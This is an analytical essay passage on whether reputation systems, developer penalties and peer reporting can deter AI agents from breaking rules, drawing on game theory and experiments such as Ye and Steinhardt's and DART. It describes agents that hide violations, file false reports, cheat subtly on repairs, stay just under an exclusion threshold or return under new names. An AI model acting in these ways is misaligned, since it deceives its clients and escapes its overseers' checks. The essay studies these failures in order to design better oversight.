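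In this illustrative example, clients judge the agent by its conduct. Suppose they also drop it after any failed job. An honest agent then loses its clients after 40 per cent of jobs, so the number of jobs it can expect to complete falls from 6 to 1.3. Breaking the rules now also helps it avoid being dropped for failure. To deter it, clients would have to discover 62 per cent of violations, eleven times as many as before.

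### What the argument assumes about the agent

A reputation system can bind an agent only if the agent cares about later jobs. Developers often train models by scoring one attempt at a time, which gives the models no direct reason to care about later ones. A developer could instead train an agent on long series of jobs in which discovered violations reduce the work it gets later. The agent could then protect its record by avoiding violations or by hiding them, and the training would strengthen whichever worked better. Instructions to value the future may also be enough for some models, as they were for o4-mini in the gossip experiments.

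Reputation can deter the agent only if no single job is worth too much. If one repair counts as much as twenty ordinary ones, a violation gains the agent 0.3 × 20, or 6, which is more than all its later work is worth. It would break the rules even if clients were certain to find out. An agent that expects its developer to replace it soon also has less to lose. If it had only one job left after the current one, clients would have to discover 37 per cent of violations to deter it, and on its last job they couldn't deter it at all.

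Clients must also discover enough of each kind of violation. If they discover one in eighteen violations on average but only one in fifty subtle ones, an agent that can tell which violations are subtle will commit only those.

Finally, the penalty has to affect whatever determines the agent's behaviour. A language model's behaviour depends largely on numbers that its developer set in training, and losing a client doesn't change them. A running agent can respond to the threat of a penalty only if it has access to its record and takes it into account. Otherwise the penalty has to influence somebody who can retrain or replace the model.

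### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Clients can't permanently drop an agent that can return under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyzes what happens when changing names is free. They were thinking of websites such as eBay, where a trader with a bad record could register again within minutes.

In one model, strangers meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up any name's history. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. If players can't change names, they can sustain cooperation by defecting on anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But if new names are free, a player can defect, gain an extra 1 and come back as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

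If players threatened to stop cooperating altogether after a single defection, cooperation in a large group would collapse almost at once, because people sometimes press the wrong key and a few enjoy causing trouble. A sturdier arrangement imposes dues on newcomers, who have to cooperate even though established players sometimes defect on them.

Suppose one player in ten leaves each round. A newcomer then meets an established player nine times in ten, and gets a payoff of −1 instead of 1 if that player defects. Anyone who changes names also gives up the chance to get 2 by defecting on a newcomer. If established players defect on newcomers 58 per cent of the time, these losses cancel the gain from defecting and changing names. Those defections on newcomers lower the average payoff by about 5 per cent. If a quarter of players left each round, established players would have to defect on newcomers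 76 per cent of the time, and the average payoff would fall by 14 per cent.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be better off than newcomers, or nobody would have a reason to keep a name. Taking from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create this gap, because the established player gains part of what the newcomer loses. Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-driven industry dynamics*, describe a similar pattern in a market where firms can change names. Firms that do badly close, some reopen under new names, and new firms have the lowest reputation.

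Anyone who runs an AI agent can rename, restart or copy it in seconds, so other agents have good reason to distrust newcomers. But users start new agents all the time for honest purposes, so treating newcomers worse would penalize many agents that had done nothing wrong. The models in *CoopEval* instead treated partners with no record better than partners that had just cooperated.

An entry fee can replace dues without anybody having to mistreat newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps out the poor. They also suggest having a trusted intermediary give each person only one name per community. With suitable encryption, the intermediary doesn't learn which name the person uses. The scheme works for people because each person can show that they haven't already received a name. Two copies of an AI agent may be identical, so the intermediary would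 have to give the name to the person or company responsible for them.

### Whose reputation is it?

A reputation that belongs to a single running agent may have no value once the job is done, as with the agents that fought over one piece of software in Anthropic's experiment.

A reputation that belongs to the model lasts longer, and clients can build it up from thousands of copies at once. But each copy then has a reason to free-ride on the others' good behaviour. If 10,000 copies share a record, one violation hardly changes it, while the violator gets the full benefit, as with overfishing in the bay. However, copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a copy that understood this might restrain itself to avoid the damage they would all do together.

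Users and developers can't change names as easily as agents can, because they have bank accounts and legal identities. A user decides what to ask of an agent and which passwords to give it, but may not know how it will carry out the task. The developer had more influence over that, and is also likely to outlast any one of its models. But clients who judge an agent by its developer's name are judging it partly by what the developer's other agents have done.

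*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) studies how a group can keep a good name when outsiders can't tell its members apart. For a simple version of the model, suppose the fishers in Marta's harbour form a cooperative and sell their fish under one label. A sound crate is worth 10 to buyers and a spoiled one nothing. Buyers know how many of the cooperative's past crates were sound but not who landed them, so every member gets the same price.

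Each member lands one crate a season, and handling it carefully costs 5. Three members in ten are always careful, one in ten never is, and the other six do whatever earns them more. Once a member has handled a crate carelessly, the cooperative has a 20 per cent chance each season of finding out and expelling them. One member in ten leaves each season for other reasons.

| The cooperative's reputation | Price per crate | A careful member's total earnings | A careless member's total earnings |
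|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9.6 | 46.2 | 34.4 |
| Poor | 5.5 | 4.5 | 19.5 |

Both a good reputation and a poor one can sustain themselves. When the cooperative's reputation is good, membership is too valuable to risk, so the six in ten are careful and the reputation stays good. Members of a cooperative with a poor reputation lose little if they are expelled, so they are careless and its reputation stays poor. A good reputation also depends on how often the cooperative catches careless members. If its chance of catching one were only 5 per cent a season, a careless member of a cooperative with a good reputation would earn 64 and a careful member 43, and the good reputation couldn't last.

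Tirole also shows that one bad period can permanently ruin a group's reputation. Members who have already cut corners have less reason to stop, and new members inherit the group's bad reputation. A firm might recover only by dismissing its whole workforce, including honest employees. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) finds that a group may keep a poor reputation even when conditions improve, and can keep a good one when conditions get worse.

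Like the cooperative, an AI developer has a name that clients know and can withdraw models it finds misbehaving. It can also replace its whole workforce at once by retiring a model, although clients still have to believe that the next one is better. But Tirole's workers behave well because they want to keep their jobs, whereas a model may be indifferent to being withdrawn. In that case, withdrawal affects which models stay in use but gives them no reason to behave well.

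When outsiders can't tell developers apart, the whole industry can share a reputation, and each developer may leave protecting it to the others. But *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* argues that sharing a reputation can also help in the short run. A group's reputation can never be as strong as the best individual one, so its members have less to gain by exploiting it.

### A promise to pause

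AI developers want a reputation for care, but customers also compare them by how well their models perform. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Keeping that promise could have made its models less competitive.

Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The ice hockey players who wouldn't wear helmets made a similar argument. Anthropic would have fallen behind other developers by pausing alone, even if it would have preferred a rule requiring everyone to pause.

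Anthropic withdrew the promise publicly, so secrecy doesn't explain why it failed. The company may have valued its place among the leading developers more than the reputation the promise earned it. It may have expected people to forgive an open withdrawal, or it may have believed its own argument that pausing while others continued would make the world less safe. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

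A developer that writes its own rules can also avoid breaking one by changing it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Unlike a trader who takes a new name, Anthropic left its old promises on record, so outsiders can see what it gave up. They can criticise the company for giving up a promise, but can't hold it to the old version. Laws are harder for a developer to change, and they also apply to its rivals. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

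In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could learn how a developer trains and tests its models, which outsiders can't tell from a model's scores. Because both companies made the promise, neither has to accept this scrutiny alone. But either could later withdraw, and the value of the evaluations depends largely on what the evaluators may see and publish.

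### Agents that report one another

Developers can't watch every agent that meets their own, so some researchers have tried letting agents police each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put language-model agents into three competitive settings, where they advertised products on social media, competed to give the better chatbot reply, or fished a shared lake. The agents' instructions listed the rules, and agents could report one another for breaking them. An agent the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the fifteen rounds.

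Half the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment were bad. In one version, Ye and Steinhardt had trained the bad agents on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to the three settings. These agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. On social media and in the chatbot contest, they also filed many false reports against competitors. When a single report could remove an agent, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. On the lake, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own future catch.

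Ye and Steinhardt then tried having a small language model check each report, and removing agents whose reports it rejected. They also tried giving each agent a reputation as a reporter, which starts at 2/3 and equals

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* and *f* are the numbers of its reports that the checker accepted and rejected. The system checks a suspect once the reputations of those who have reported it add up to 2/3. An agent with a poor reputation can therefore no longer trigger a check by itself.

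Under this formula, a liar can keep a reputation of 2/3 by filing two true reports for each false one. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made the penalty escalate, so that the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. To keep a reputation of 2/3, an agent now needs 6 true reports if it has filed one false report, and 36 if it has filed three. If it files 300 reports and wants to finish with at least 2/3, it can include 100 false ones under the simple formula but only 9 under the escalating one.

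The table shows how selectively each system removed the bad agents that Ye and Steinhardt trained. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random.

| | Social media | Chatbot | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes an agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Simple reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
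| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters did worse than chance in the chatbot contest, partly because good agents also make mistakes. In other versions, Ye and Steinhardt instructed the bad agents to win at all costs or to misuse reports. Checking alone sometimes beat reputation there, but escalating reputation came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

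Ye and Steinhardt also prove that, under the escalating formula, any agent that keeps filing a fixed share of false reports eventually loses all its influence. Their proof assumes that the agent never adapts and that the checker makes no mistakes. The result also applies to honest agents that make mistakes. An agent that is wrong in 2 per cent of its reports falls below its starting reputation after about 800. The experiment was too short for this to matter, but a permanent system would need some way to discount old errors.

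An agent's reputation in this system depends only on its conduct as a reporter, so the agent can't improve it by winning votes or catching fish. The experiment measured which agents the system removed, so it doesn't show whether any agent behaved better in order to stay.

Agents could also easily escape the system if they could return under new names. One false report lowers a new agent's reputation from 2/3 to 1/2 under the simple formula, and to 1/3 under the escalating one. The agent could get back to 2/3 at once by taking a new name, so newcomers would have to begin with less influence, as Friedman and Resnick's argument implies.

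### A reputation for finished work

*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a system that divides a project into tasks and assigns each one according to the agents' skills, reputations and workloads. The system keeps its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, but a record can still leave out how an agent got its result.

DART's reputation score rises when an agent succeeds, produces high-quality work, passes an output check and has the right skills for the task. It falls when the agent is late or has often failed. The score therefore depends mostly on results. The agent's conduct affects it only if the output check covers conduct, for example because the task's specification includes a rule about conduct.

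The system also gives each piece of work an "anomaly" score from 0 to 1. Failure contributes up to 0.30, poor quality 0.25, a failed check 0.25, unsuitable skills 0.10 and lateness 0.10. If the scores for an agent's last five tasks average 0.65 or more, DART excludes the agent permanently.

Suppose an agent's skills match its tasks at 0.9, and it refuses a task because it can't finish it without breaking a rule. If the refusal counts as a failure with zero quality and no passed check, the agent's anomaly score is 0.81. An agent that breaks the rule and delivers perfect work on time scores 0.01. If the check catches the violation, that score rises only to 0.26, which can never lead to exclusion by itself. Four refusals in five tasks would be enough to exclude the agent that refuses.

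Kumal and colleagues tested DART with 19 honest agents and 3 attackers programmed to spoil 100, 70 and 60 per cent of their work. DART excluded the attackers after 2, 11 and 20 rounds respectively, and excluded no honest agents. But unlike these attackers, an agent that breaks rules in order to succeed produces good results.

Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the threshold might stay below it. The attacker that spoiled 60 per cent of its work could have stayed below the threshold by spacing the spoiled tasks evenly. Three spoiled tasks in every five would give an average of about 0.61 at most, so DART would never have excluded it.

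A poor reputation also does little harm to an agent that avoids exclusion. With equal weights on the three parts of DART's selection formula, an agent with a perfect reputation is at most 1.4 times as likely to get a task as an equally skilled and busy agent with the worst reputation. ΔV in the condition for restraint is therefore small. Adding reputation to a system that assigned tasks by skill alone raised the success rate from 89.1 to 90.4 per cent, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs.

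### Punishing the developer instead

A reputation system may bind an agent even if none of this makes the agent care about its reputation. If clients, courts or regulators punish developers for what their agents do, developers have a reason to train agents that follow the rules.

Punishing developers can also work when each agent has little chance of being caught. Suppose a developer's agents do 5 million jobs a year and break a rule in one job per 1,000, and clients discover only one violation in 1,000. The agents then commit 5,000 violations a year, and the chance that clients discover at least one is over 99 per cent. Because copies of a model behave alike, one discovery can lead people to look for the same fault in the rest. A fine for that one violation would deter little, so the penalty should reflect how often the model probably does the same thing elsewhere.

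The developer can respond by changing what its training rewards and by withdrawing models that misbehave in tests. The agents don't need to know that anyone is keeping a record. Tirole's firm works similarly, since buyers punish the firm as a whole and the firm deals with the individuals it catches.

Penalties on users can help too, because users decide which agents to hire and what to ask of them. A user who has to pay for the damage done by a stolen password has less reason to prefer the agent that completes 90 per cent of its jobs. But a small user might close down and start again under another name, so penalties work best when users have assets or a licence to lose.

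These penalties work only if someone discovers the violations. A developer that trains only against the cases outsiders report may end up with agents that cheat subtly, as in the program-repair example, and clients who see better results would send it more work. The developer might not know its agents were cheating, and heavy penalties could discourage it from checking, since its own tests might become evidence against it. A lighter penalty for self-reported violations would reduce this problem, but developers can report only the violations they find.
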